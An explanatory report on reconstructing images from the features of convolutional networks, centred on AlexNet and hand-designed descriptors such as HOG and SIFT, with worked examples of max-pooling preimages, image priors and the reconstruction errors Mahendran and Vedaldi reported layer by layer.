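# Reconstructing images from the features of convolutional networks

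## What it means to invert a vision network

Feature inversion means reconstructing an input from the numbers that a fixed neural network computed for it. In computer vision, the input is a picture, and the network is usually one trained to name the object in the picture. The network is made of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are the picture's features, or activations, at that layer. To invert a layer, a researcher tries to reconstruct the picture from those features alone. The reconstruction is evidence of what information about the picture the layer kept.

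Work on inverting modern networks began in 2014, when Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for an image whose features match the given ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn features back into images. Both papers studied AlexNet, which is also the running example here. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes its design. A variant of AlexNet won the 2012 round of ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

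### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet takes in a colour image 227 pixels wide and 227 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts from 154,587 numbers. (Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote 224 pixels, but the sizes of the later layers only come out right with 227, the figure in both inversion papers.)

The basic operation is convolution. A kernel, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a kernel with two weights, (−1, 1), turns a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 10, 80, 80 into the outputs 0, 70, 0, so it responds only to the edge. If every pixel were 20 units brighter, the outputs would be the same, so the overall brightness can't be recovered from this kernel alone. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each 11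 pixels square and three colours deep, with weights set by training. Each kernel moves four pixels at a time and produces a 55 × 55 grid of outputs, called a map.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. If the row of pixels is reversed to 80, 80, 10, 10, the small kernel gives 0, −70, 0. ReLU turns that into 0, 0, 0, the same as for a blank row. Another kernel with the signs swapped, (1, −1), would detect the edge, so whether the edge is lost permanently depends on what else the layer computes.

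Max-pooling shrinks the maps. A window moves over each map and passes on only the largest value inside it. AlexNet's windows are three values wide and three high and move by two, so neighbouring windows overlap. In the opening layer they cut each map from 55 × 55 values to 27 × 27. Pooling also takes place in the second and fifth convolutional layers. (The first two layers include a rescaling step as well, which divides each value by a measure of how active other kernels are at the same position.)

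The later convolutional layers repeat the pattern on the maps they receive, with smaller kernels. Each layer combines values from a neighbourhood in the layer before, so a single value in a deeper layer depends on a larger patch of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi give the width of that patch as 11 pixels at the first convolution, 51 at the second and 163 at the fifth.

AlexNet ends with three fully connected layers, of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 numbers. Each output in these layers is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, and the outputs are no longer arranged in a grid. The last 1,000 numbers are the logits, one score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This step loses almost no information, since the probabilities determine the logits up to one constant added to all of them.

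The sizes below follow the supplement of Dosovitskiy and Brox, who take a layer's features after its ReLU, pooling and rescaling.

| Layer | Shape of the features | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 |
| CONV1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 |
| CONV2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 |
| CONV3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 |
| CONV4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 |
| CONV5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 |
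| FC6 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| FC8 (logits) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Mahendran and Vedaldi, like Dosovitskiy and Brox, used a near-copy of AlexNet distributed with the software library Caffe. Mahendran and Vedaldi count every operation as a separate layer, which gives 20 layers, while Dosovitskiy and Brox count eight. The layer Mahendran and Vedaldi call "relu7" is Dosovitskiy and Brox's FC7, and "mpool5" is CONV5.

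### Which details are gone, and at which layer

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs with the sole objective of maximizing the probability it assigned to the correct label. They note that a label chosen from a thousand classes carries about 10 bits of information. The input, at eight bits per value, takes up more than a million bits. The objective doesn't reward the network for keeping any information about the image beyond what it needs to predict the label.

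Some of the training even works against inversion. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged their training set by cutting shifted patches out of each photograph, mirroring them and altering the strength of the colours, while keeping the label the same. They changed the colours because an object's identity doesn't depend on the strength or tint of the light on it. A network trained this way is rewarded for giving the same answer to all these versions, and the easy way to do that would be to discard position, left-right orientation and tint at some point in the network.

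The question in 2014 was therefore which details are lost at which layer, if a network learns to ignore what is irrelevant to the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from what they called a common hypothesis, that features collapse irrelevant differences such as illumination or viewpoint. Dosovitskiy and Brox observed that the fully connected layers in principle need not preserve any information about colour or location. One can often tell what a hand-designed image descriptor discards from its definition. For example, a descriptor that records only differences in brightness drops the absolute level. AlexNet has 60 million learned weights and no comparable definition, so finding out what it discards requires an experiment.

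The counts in the table are only a rough guide to what a network discards. The image has about 155 times as many numbers as the 1,000 logits, so the logits are unlikely to preserve everything in it. But the counts don't show which details are lost, and some networks don't reduce the count at all. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes an encoder from CLIP, a later family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. The encoder maps an image of 224 × 224 × 3 values to features of shape 14 × 14 × 768, and both contain 150,528 numbers. If such an encoder discards something, the cause is what it learned rather than a lack of room.

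Researchers still ask much the same question. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, ask how a system that supposedly abstracts away from details can also preserve the fine-grained information that later processing needs. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) reports an experiment on ResNet-50, a deeper successor of AlexNet, that feeds the complete set of features from each of several depths to both an inverse network and a classifier. This allows a comparison between what can be recovered from a layer and what can be classified from it.

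Inversion reconstructs a particular image from its features to measure how much of the image they hold. This differs from recovering training data, which starts from the trained network and tries to extract pictures it learned from. The 100 photographs that Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed from AlexNet were not used to train it, so the network could not have memorised them.

### Preimages and invariance

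Let Φ be the function that maps an image to its features at some layer, and let x₀ be the original image. A preimage is any image x for which Φ(x) = Φ(x₀). The original image is always a preimage, and there may be many others. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe their aim as studying the whole class of images that share the same features. The differences among the images in a class are exactly the details that the layer has dropped, so the layer loses nothing if every class contains only one image.

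An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the features the same, exactly or nearly. It is easy to confuse with a weaker property. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call a representation equivariant to a transformation g if some fixed map M takes the old features to the new ones:

Φ(gx) ≈ M Φ(x), for every image x.

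When a picture shifts ten pixels to the right, its convolutional feature map shifts with it, apart from effects at the borders and from sampling. This property is called equivariance, and it means the object's position can still be read from the map. The position is lost only under invariance, the special case in which M leaves the features unchanged, so that the shifted picture has the same features as the original.

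If two images have identical features at one layer, they have identical features at every later layer, so a detail recovered from the logits must have been present in every layer before them. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) states this as a proposition about groups of transformations. The argument fails when the features are only nearly identical, because a later layer may enlarge a difference that has shrunk almost to nothing at CONV5. Much of the dispute in this field concerns such differences, which are present in the features but may be very faint.

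### Max-pooling by hand

Max-pooling the signal (3, 1, 2, 5) in pairs keeps the larger of 3 and 1 and the larger of 2 and 5, so the features are (3, 5). Unlike AlexNet's pooling windows, these do not overlap, which keeps the arithmetic short.

Going backwards from (3, 5), we know only that the first pair has a maximum of 3 and the second a maximum of 5. The preimages therefore include (1, 3, 5, 2), (3, 3, 5, 5), (3, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5, 0). If the entries are whole numbers from zero up, 7 pairs have a maximum of 3 and 11 have a maximum of 5, which makes 77 preimages. If fractions are allowed, there are infinitely many. The invariances are swapping the numbers within a pair and changing the smaller number to anything that does not exceed the larger.

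A reconstruction can be scored by its feature-space error, which is the distance between its features and the target features, or by its image-space error, which is the distance between the reconstruction itself and the original image. Both distances here are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

| Candidate | Its features | Feature-space error | Image-space error |
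|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 5), the original | (3, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 4, 5) | (3, 5) | 0 | 2.83 |
| (1, 3, 5, 2) | (3, 5) | 0 | 5.10 |
| (0, 3, 5, 0) | (3, 5) | 0 | 6.86 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 5.83 | 6.24 |
| (2.14, 2.14, 3.64, 3.64) | (2.14, 3.64) | 1.61 | 2.56 |

The candidate (0, 3, 5, 0) matches the features perfectly, yet it is further from the original than a signal of all zeros. A reconstruction can therefore match the features perfectly and still be a poor picture, and trying to improve the match further would not help because the feature error is already zero.

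Choosing among preimages requires information beyond the features. An image prior can supply it by assuming something about what natural images look like, and that assumption can be written by hand or learned from examples. Suppose we assume that natural signals are smooth and measure roughness as the sum of squared differences between neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise a two-dimensional version of this sum. The original scores 14. The smoothest preimage, (3, 3, 4, 5), scores 2 and is much closer to the original than the two scrambled candidates are. But the features fixed only the two maxima, and the order within each pair and the two middle values came from the prior. If the original had been (0, 3, 5, 0), the procedure would still have returned (3, 3, 4, 5), which would look just as plausible but be 5.92 away from the original.

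The last row of the table is the average of all 77 whole-number preimages. It has the lowest image-space error of any candidate apart from the original, but it is not a preimage, since pooling it gives (2.14, 3.64). The two values in each pair are also equal, which is the one-dimensional counterpart of a blur. A method designed for small image-space error will therefore tend to give a different kind of answer from one designed for small feature-space error, even when both start from the same features and work correctly.

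The founding methods minimize different errors. Mahendran and Vedaldi search for an image with low feature-space error, using a prior to guide the search, while Dosovitskiy and Brox train a decoder to reduce image-space error. Both pairs report error as a fraction of an average distance, but Mahendran and Vedaldi use the distance between the features of different test images, and Dosovitskiy and Brox use the distance between the images themselves, so their percentages are not comparable. Image-space error is also an unreliable guide to what a person would call a good likeness, because a sharp picture shifted by a few pixels can have a larger error than a blurry one in the right place. Onoo and colleagues count an image as recovered only if it is within a set pixel distance of the original, and they separately measure how far its features are from the original's.

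## Inversion before deep vision networks, 1986–2014

Backpropagation trains a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output. The same method can calculate the effect of a small change in the input. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, kept the weights fixed, specified a desired output and adjusted the input until the network produced it. He pointed out that given any two of the input, the weights and the output, one can solve for the third. Ordinary use of a network solves for the output, training solves for the weights, and inversion solves for the input.

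His tiny test network took in three letters and gave the sound of one of them. He trained it on seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. He then ran it backwards to get spelling from sound. Williams started every letter at the same low value, made about 50 small adjustments for each sound, and read off the letter with the highest value in each position. After the first two sounds of "was", which "won" shares, the leading letters spelled "wos". The final z sound then changed the vowel to "a". "Wos" is not one of the seven words, but the letter values behind it matched the required sound well. Williams concluded that inversion is generally underdetermined, so one must either satisfy several targets at once or accept the solution nearest to some starting point.

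In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the same method independently and also found that the answer depends on where the search starts. Linden (1992) later wrote a short history in a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*. He mentions experiments with handwritten digits and describes using inversion to generate counterexamples near the boundary between two classes, which a person could label and add to the training set. But most of the later work he lists concerns control, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In that work, researchers inverted a model of the machine to find the action that would produce a desired state.

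Two things probably made the method of little use for photographs. First, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, the early work used no prior for natural images, and a photograph leaves far more room than three letters do for a result like "wos". Second, much of computer vision relied on hand-designed descriptors rather than neural networks, and these descriptors lacked convenient derivatives. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) tried gradient descent on one such descriptor, estimating the derivatives numerically, and got poor results. They blamed the descriptor's sensitivity to noise and the many local minima, points where the search stalls because every small step makes the match worse.

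### What SIFT and HOG compute

The two most important descriptors here are SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which Lowe published in 1999, and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which Dalal and Triggs published in 2005. Both start from the gradient at each pixel, which gives the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steeply it rises. They divide the image into small square cells, eight pixels wide in the example in the VLFeat software tutorial *HOG features*. In each cell, they add up the strength of the gradients pointing in each of a few directions. They then group neighbouring cells into blocks and divide the values in each block by their overall magnitude.

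Suppose the brightness in a cell changes at only two pixels, rising by 30 towards the right at one and by 40 towards the top at the other. The histogram holds 30 for "right", 40 for "up" and zero elsewhere. Its length as a vector is 50, so normalising this cell alone gives 0.6 and 0.8. Making every pixel in the patch brighter by the same amount changes nothing, as with the two-weight kernel earlier. Halving the contrast gives 15 and 20, which also normalise to 0.6 and 0.8. Swapping the two gradients' positions leaves the histogram unchanged too, since it doesn't record where in the cell a gradient was.

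HOG and SIFT therefore discard absolute brightness, contrast and exact position by design. According to the 2014 paper *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?*, gradients are pooled over small regions to remove sensitivity to the exact location of edges. The descriptors also lose some information about the gradients themselves. The HOG variant that Mahendran and Vedaldi study has 18 directions and assigns each gradient wholly to one of them, so gradients at 3 and 9 degrees count as the same. SIFT has only eight directions but splits each gradient between the two nearest, which preserves more of the angle. Both descriptors also cap normalised values at 0.2.

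A SIFT descriptor consists of 128 numbers, one for each of eight directions in each cell of a 4 × 4 block. Software usually computes it only at "interest regions", patches with distinctive contrast, after rotating and rescaling each patch to a standard form. HOG covers a whole image window, which is why object detectors used it. Both descriptors keep some information about position. The cells have known places, and the implementations that Mahendran and Vedaldi describe divide a gradient between neighbouring cells according to how close it is to each, so even a shift within a cell changes the descriptor slightly.

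### Borrowed patches, single bits and jigsaws

In 2001, Oliva and Torralba reconstructed images from gist, a coarse descriptor that summarizes the layout of a whole scene. In 2011, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez reconstructed them from SIFT descriptors in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*. Their motive was privacy. The owner of a photograph might send only its descriptors to an outside search service to avoid sharing the picture, and the paper showed how much of the picture the service could recover.

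They assumed that an attacker has the SIFT descriptors along with the position, shape and orientation of each interest region. For each descriptor, the method finds the most similar one in a database of about 6.8 million descriptors from 1,491 other photographs, all holiday snapshots. It cuts out the patch that the match came from, warps it to the right shape and pastes it into place. It pastes large patches first and smaller ones on top, because large patches are more likely to be degraded by stretching. It then corrects colour and brightness to hide the seams. Some pixels lie under more than a hundred regions and others under none, and the method fills the gaps by interpolating smoothly from their edges.

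The results were rough but understandable, even when the database contained no picture of the same scene. Famous monuments were easy to recognise. Buildings and text came out better than plants or people, and viewers could locate cars but not tell their make. The colours were often wrong, and a black-and-white photograph was reconstructed in colour. Every pixel outside the interpolated gaps came from a photograph in the database, so the fine detail doesn't show what SIFT keeps. But the experiment shows that the descriptors were specific enough to retrieve patches from which a person could understand the scene.

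d'Angelo, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *From Bits to Images*, did without the database. They inverted BRIEF and FREAK, descriptors that compare the brightness of pairs of spots in a patch and keep a single bit for each pair, recording which spot is brighter. Each bit rules out about half of the possible orderings and gives no amounts. To choose among the images that remain, the method relies on a hand-written image prior, which EPFL's *Reconstructing images from 1-bit quantized local descriptors* identifies as sparsity in wavelets. Wavelets are small wave-shaped patterns at different scales, and a natural image needs only a few of them at high strength. Apart from that assumption the method needs only the list of spots being compared. It recovered recognisable image content, which is stronger evidence about the descriptor than a collage of retrieved patches, since no other photograph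 supplied the detail.

A bag of visual words assigns each local descriptor in an image to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary and counts how often each entry occurs, discarding the descriptors' positions. According to *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), Kato and Harada inverted this representation in 2014 by treating the task as a jigsaw puzzle. The counts record only which pieces the picture contains, so the arrangement has to be inferred from how well pieces fit together and from what pictures usually look like.

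### HOGgles and a detector's mistakes

Vondrick and colleagues wanted to know why object detectors made absurd errors, such as finding a car in a patch of sea water. Their detector computed HOG features and applied a learned classifier to them. The fault could lie in the features, the classifier or the training data, and it was hard to tell which by looking at the numbers.

Their inversion method, paired dictionary learning, uses about a thousand small image fragments, each coupled with a corresponding fragment of HOG features. It learns both sets together from about a million examples. Write U for the image fragments, V for the HOG fragments and y for the features to invert. The method looks for a short list of weights α that makes Vα as close as possible to y, then applies the same weights to the image fragments:

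reconstruction = Uα, where α minimises ‖Vα − y‖² and the sum of the absolute weights stays below a limit.

The method takes under two seconds, but it never computes the HOG features of the finished picture, so the result may not be a preimage.

They compared it with three simpler methods. The first trains a detector on the single example and averages the patches it ranks highest in a large database. The second, ridge regression, predicts the pixels from the features with a single matrix multiplication. The third searches directly for an image whose HOG features match, considering only combinations of basic image patterns. To test how readable the pictures were, they asked online workers to assign inversions of 2,000 object windows to one of 20 categories, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The "glyph" in the table is the diagram researchers had normally used to display HOG, with small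 strokes showing the edge directions in each cell.

| Method | Correlation with original pixels | Objects people named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged detections | 0.671 | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8% |
| Direct search | 0.620 | 35.5% |
| Paired dictionary | 0.637 | 38.3% |
| HOG glyph | not applicable | 19.1% |

The two methods with the best pixel scores produced the inversions that people found hardest to read. Vondrick and colleagues attribute the blur of ridge regression to HOG ignoring small shifts. Many images with slightly displaced edges have the same features, and the regression returns their average, which keeps only the coarse structure. The average of the 77 pooling preimages was flat for the same reason. The glyph that researchers had been using to inspect their features was also hard to read, and even PhD students in computer vision scored only 23.3% with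 it.

Some of the content of the new pictures came from the dictionary. HOG does not explicitly encode colour, but when the researchers trained the dictionary on colour images, it usually coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned which textures tend to be green or blue. It gave man-made objects arbitrary colours. Other unexpected details came from the features. A photograph of a man in a dark room inverted to a picture with a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, because normalisation amplifies faint gradients that a person would not notice.

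Vondrick and colleagues made their main discovery by inverting the HOG features of an object detector's most confident false alarms. The resulting pictures looked like correct detections. In one, sea water looked like a car. They concluded that the features caused these errors, and that a better classifier or more training data would be unlikely to remove them.

To check this, they had people do the classifier's job. Twenty-five workers judged each HOG picture, and the researchers scored the combined ranking by average precision, where 1 is perfect. The workers beat the detector on chairs (0.63 to 0.51) and cats (0.78 to 0.58), but the detector did better on cars (0.87 to 0.83) and people (0.79 to 0.69). The workers scored 0.96 on chairs when they saw the original photographs. Vondrick and colleagues took the drop from 0.96 to 0.63 as a measure of what HOG discards, and suspected that HOG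 was too lossy for high-performance detection.

That inference goes a little too far. The workers saw the output of the inversion, so the drop includes whatever the inversion failed to recover. Vondrick and colleagues found that a much slower procedure, which drew random triangles for days and kept those that improved the match, recovered finer detail that the inversion had missed. Mahendran and Vedaldi later matched HOG features much more closely, and the trained decoders of Dosovitskiy and Brox produced very realistic images from both HOG and SIFT. The cat and chair results also cast some doubt on the claim that the detector had reached the limit of its features. The explanation of individual false alarms is better supported, because there the people and the detector made the same mistake.

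### Different pictures with the same descriptor

The readable reconstructions seemed to conflict with a result in *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor* (Tatu, Lauze and colleagues, 2011). Tatu and colleagues asked how many images share a HOG descriptor, and whether they all show the same kind of object. They altered one image until it had the HOG descriptor of a different image, though it still looked like the original. If pictures of different things can share a descriptor, it is hard to see how anyone could recover the right picture from the descriptor.

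The trick worked when the patches that HOG describes barely overlapped, and worked less well as the overlap grew. With more overlap, several descriptors constrain each pixel, which leaves less freedom to disguise the image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, who describe the result as one about SIFT, reply that the contradiction is only apparent, because making the two descriptors match requires adding finely structured noise that is very unlikely to occur in a natural photograph. They compare it to the imperceptible noise that can change the class a neural network assigns to an image. An inversion method restricted to natural-looking images will not return images containing such noise.

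This resolves the puzzle, but it requires accepting that the descriptor alone does not determine the picture and relying on the image prior to exclude the other candidates. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence about natural images that share a descriptor, but provides little evidence about the other pixel arrays that share it.

Different natural-looking images can match the same features. In 2015 Vondrick and colleagues extended the dictionary method to return several images for one set of features, adding a penalty for any new image that resembled the earlier ones. The images recovered from the HOG features of a man differed slightly in the position of his head and the edges behind him, by about as much as the HOG cells allow. Those recovered from AlexNet's CONV5 features were blurry but kept rough shapes and colours, and some varied slightly in hue.

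### Deconvolutional networks and class images

Two methods from 2013 also produced images from convolutional networks, but neither is inversion. Zeiler and Fergus built a deconvolutional network, which traces a chosen activation in a deep layer back to the pixels responsible. It records the position of the maximum in each pooling window on the way forward, then returns each value to that position on the way back.

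In the earlier pooling example, (3, 1, 2, 5) became (3, 5). A deconvolutional network would also have stored that the 3 came first in its pair and the 5 second, so it would return (3, 0, 0, 5), with both numbers in their original positions. The features (3, 5) don't contain those positions, so a sharp outline from a deconvolutional network isn't evidence that the deep layer kept the position of the edge. More generally, Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that the deconvolutional network uses auxiliary information from intermediate layers to show how an output arose, whereas their inversion uses only the final features to find out what the output preserves.

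Simonyan and colleagues made images for whole classes, such as "goose", by adjusting the pixels to raise the class's score, with a penalty to keep the pixel values from growing too large. Like Williams, they ran the gradient back to the input, but they used it to increase a single score rather than to match a complete output. They also had no original image to compare the result with. A class image can show which patterns raise the goose score, but not whether the network, given a particular photograph of a goose, still holds the colour of the water or the side of the frame the bird was on.

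## Searching for an image that matches the features, 2014–2016

Mahendran and Vedaldi took the method that Williams had tried on three-letter words and applied it to photographs. They start from random noise and change the pixels by gradient descent until the features match the target. Their main addition is an image prior made of two penalties on the candidate image. The method needs only the derivatives of a representation, so they could run the same algorithm on HOG, SIFT and every layer of AlexNet.

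The search looks for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x),

where Φ₀ stands for the target features. The fraction is the matching term, the squared distance between the candidate's features and the target divided by the squared length of the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a candidate whose features are all zero, whichever layer is under study. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image, treating its pixel values as one long vector. It allows the search to work with small numbers while the network receives pixel values of the usual size, which matters for the first few layers. The weights λ_α and λ_V set the strength of the penalties.

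The range penalty R_α is the sum of the pixel values, each raised to the sixth power after subtracting the mean. Doubling one of these mean-subtracted values multiplies its penalty by 64, so the penalty is small for ordinary values and very large for extreme ones. The penalty is needed because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, representations are largely insensitive to the scale of the pixel values, so the features alone would do little to determine the picture's contrast.

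R_V is a smoothness penalty called total variation. It compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^{β/2}.

In a colour image, both penalties apply to each colour channel separately. Standard total variation has β = 1. With β = 2, the penalty is the sum of squared differences, as in the earlier max-pooling example.

### Why total variation leaves spikes

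When β = 1, the penalty depends on how much the brightness changes along a path but not on how abruptly it changes. A single jump of 10 receives the same penalty as ten steps of 1. This is usually considered an advantage because it permits sharp edges, but it causes trouble when a layer subsamples the image. AlexNet subsamples by moving its first kernels four pixels at a time, and also by pooling. The features then constrain some parts of the image more tightly than others, and the prior determines what goes in between.

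Suppose the features require one pixel to be 4 units brighter than a flat background but don't constrain its neighbours. The search could raise only that pixel, or it could also raise its four neighbours by 1 unit each to make a gentler bump.

| Candidate | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel raised by 4 | 13.7 | 64 |
| The same pixel raised by 4, its four neighbours by 1 | 18.8 | 48 |

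With β = 1, the isolated spike has a smaller penalty than the bump because its brightness changes around a very short boundary, but with β = 2 its penalty is larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw this in their reconstructions from AlexNet's first layer, where β = 1 left spikes at the sampled locations and β = 2 removed them. However, β = 2 also penalises real edges more heavily, so the pictures look washed out.

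They note that an exponent below 1 would better fit the brightness changes in natural photographs, but they chose β = 2 because the lower exponent makes the spikes worse. The prior therefore partly corrects an artefact of the search, and the softness it gives the images isn't evidence that a layer has lost information about edges.

The descent uses momentum: each step is 0.9 times the previous step plus a new move down the gradient, so moves that keep pointing the same way build up to ten times their original size. After a few hundred steps the step size drops tenfold, and the search continues until it settles. The objective has many local minima, and different random starts lead to different images, so Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstruct the same target several times to see what varies. According to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), the starting point, the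 prior and the path of the descent together determine which of the possible preimages the search finds.

### HOG and dense SIFT

Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt the hand-designed descriptors as small convolutional networks so that they could compute derivatives. Fixed filters compute the gradients, a thresholding step sorts them by direction, and further layers pool and normalise the results. They used dense SIFT, which computes descriptors on a regular grid over the whole image instead of at selected interest regions.

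They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs. The score is the feature-space error divided by the average distance between the features of different photographs in the set, so another photograph picked at random from the set would score about 100%.

| Descriptor | Method | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles | 66.2% | 13.7 |
| HOG | Search | 28.1% | 7.9 |
| HOG with bilinear binning | Search | 10.7% | 5.2 |
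| Dense SIFT | Search | 10.9% | 7.5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to HOGgles, because only the search directly minimises the quantity used to score both methods. But the pictures from the search also looked better. The search was slower, taking 60 seconds on a processor that ran HOGgles in two or three. Vondrick and colleagues had also tried a direct search, and Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their advantage over it to a better choice of prior and to having the derivatives.

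With bilinear binning, HOG splits gradients between directions as SIFT does. This change alone reduced the error from 28% to 11%, perhaps partly because it made the search easier. Under the original rule, turning an edge slightly usually leaves its direction bin unchanged, so the derivatives give little guidance about which way to turn it.

The last two rows of the table have almost equal errors, but the dense SIFT pictures were much more detailed than the HOG ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed this to HOG's heavier normalisation, which discards more of the image. The error measures only how closely the search matched the values in a descriptor, and those values can be matched just as closely when they record less detail.

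Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated these tests for their 2016 journal article and obtained 60.1%, 36.6%, 11.6% and 9.4% in the same order. This time they divided the squared distance by the squared length of the target features, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi expected AlexNet to be much harder to invert than HOG, because it is larger and deeper and learned its weights from data. They inverted each of its 20 operations separately, using the same 100 photographs and three different weights on the smoothness penalty. The table gives the errors for the eight layers, using this report's names for them. Bold type marks the weight they preferred for each layer.

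| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | **20.3%** | 28.2% | 48.1% |
| CONV2 | 15.9% | **18.4%** | 32.4% |
| CONV3 | 16.5% | **15.1%** | 26.9% |
| CONV4 | 13.8% | **14.0%** | 23.9% |
| CONV5 | 16.6% | 15.5% | **19.0%** |
| FC6 | 15.8% | 13.7% | **18.7%** |
| FC7 | 10.5% | 10.8% | **15.5%** |
| FC8 (logits) | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

With the preferred weights, the error exceeds 20% at only four of the 20 operations. Mahendran and Vedaldi were somewhat surprised to conclude that convolutional networks are not much harder to invert than HOG.

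Some of the remaining error comes from the search. At CONV3, raising the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.5 to 5 lowers the error from 16.5% to 15.1%. If the search always found the best image, a heavier penalty could never improve the match, because it only adds a competing objective. The search with the lighter penalty must therefore have stopped short of the best match, so the percentages don't directly measure what a layer has lost.

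Reconstructions from the first few layers were nearly exact copies of the original photograph. Those from the remaining convolutional layers became fuzzier but were still photographically faithful. From FC6 onwards, the reconstructions contained parts that resembled those in the original but were not identical to them or in the same places. A few of these parts were still recognisable in reconstructions from the logits.

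The growing fuzziness is hard to interpret, because the smoothness penalty is a hundred times heavier for the deep layers than for the first ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weights partly by eye, preferring pictures that a person could understand. The switch from a faithful picture to a rearranged one is better evidence, because CONV5 and FC6 have the same preferred weight, so a difference in the penalty can't explain why their pictures differ.

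Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from FC7 and the logits contained several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and sizes. The features of these reconstructions nearly match those of the photograph, so these layers only weakly constrain the number of flamingos and their positions, at least among the images the search can reach. This is unsurprising, because the network was trained only to predict the correct label.

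However, the deep layers keep more information than the image's class. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the features of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the ImageNet classes, and distinctive elements of the pattern appeared even in reconstructions from the deepest layers.

Strangely, many of the reconstructions also had large green regions. The smoothness penalty treats all colours equally, and the green remained when Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the penalty. It also appeared in reconstructions of ten other photographs with no green patches, and with a network trained to recognise places instead of objects. They concluded that the green comes from the network and not from the prior. Whatever the cause of the green, a colour in a reconstruction from a deep layer isn't reliable evidence that the photograph contained it.

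### Inverting part of a layer

The search can also match only some of the features. To see which part of the picture a small group of neurons depends on, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from just the central 5 × 5 positions in each convolutional layer.

The architecture determines which region of the image can influence these positions. At the first convolution, each value depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, and neighbouring patches start 4 pixels apart, so five in a row span 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels. At the third convolution, patches are 99 pixels wide and start 16 pixels apart, so five span 163 pixels. At the fifth, five span 227 pixels, the full width of the image.

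The penalties flatten any part of the picture that doesn't help to match the selected features. In some layers, the part that remained was significantly smaller than the region that the architecture allows to affect those features, so the neurons depend mainly on the middle of their patches. The true region of influence may be somewhat larger than it appears in the pictures, because the penalties would also erase details that affect the features only faintly.

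Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted groups of channels separately. AlexNet's early layers contain two groups that don't exchange any values until the third convolution. Inverting one group recovered the picture's colours, and inverting the other recovered brightness and sharper edges. In their 2014 preprint, they describe the split as one between low-frequency colour, which varies slowly across the image, and high-frequency brightness. They point out that nothing in the network's design directly encourages this split, so it must have arisen in training.

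This result also shows that inversion can be useful even when the reconstruction is imperfect. Both groups receive the same photograph, and the researchers invert both with the same prior, so a systematic difference between the two reconstructions probably comes from the features.

### A small error and an unfaithful picture

The logits have the lowest error in the table, 8.5%, although their pictures are among the least faithful. A later layer can't recover what an earlier one has lost, so the logits can't keep more of the image than FC7, even though FC7's error is higher, at 15.5%.

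This is because the error measures how well the search reproduced the 1,000 scores, and many different combinations of the image's 154,587 adjustable values can produce them. A layer that ignores the number and position of flamingos is easy to match, since an image with three flamingos in the wrong places can still match its features.

The scale of the error also changes from one layer to the next. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the error by the average distance between the features of different photographs at that layer, because a distance of 0.1 could be large where features lie close together and negligible where they are spread out. The resulting percentage is useful for comparing methods, such as HOGgles and the search, on one layer, but not for ranking layers by how much of the image they preserve.

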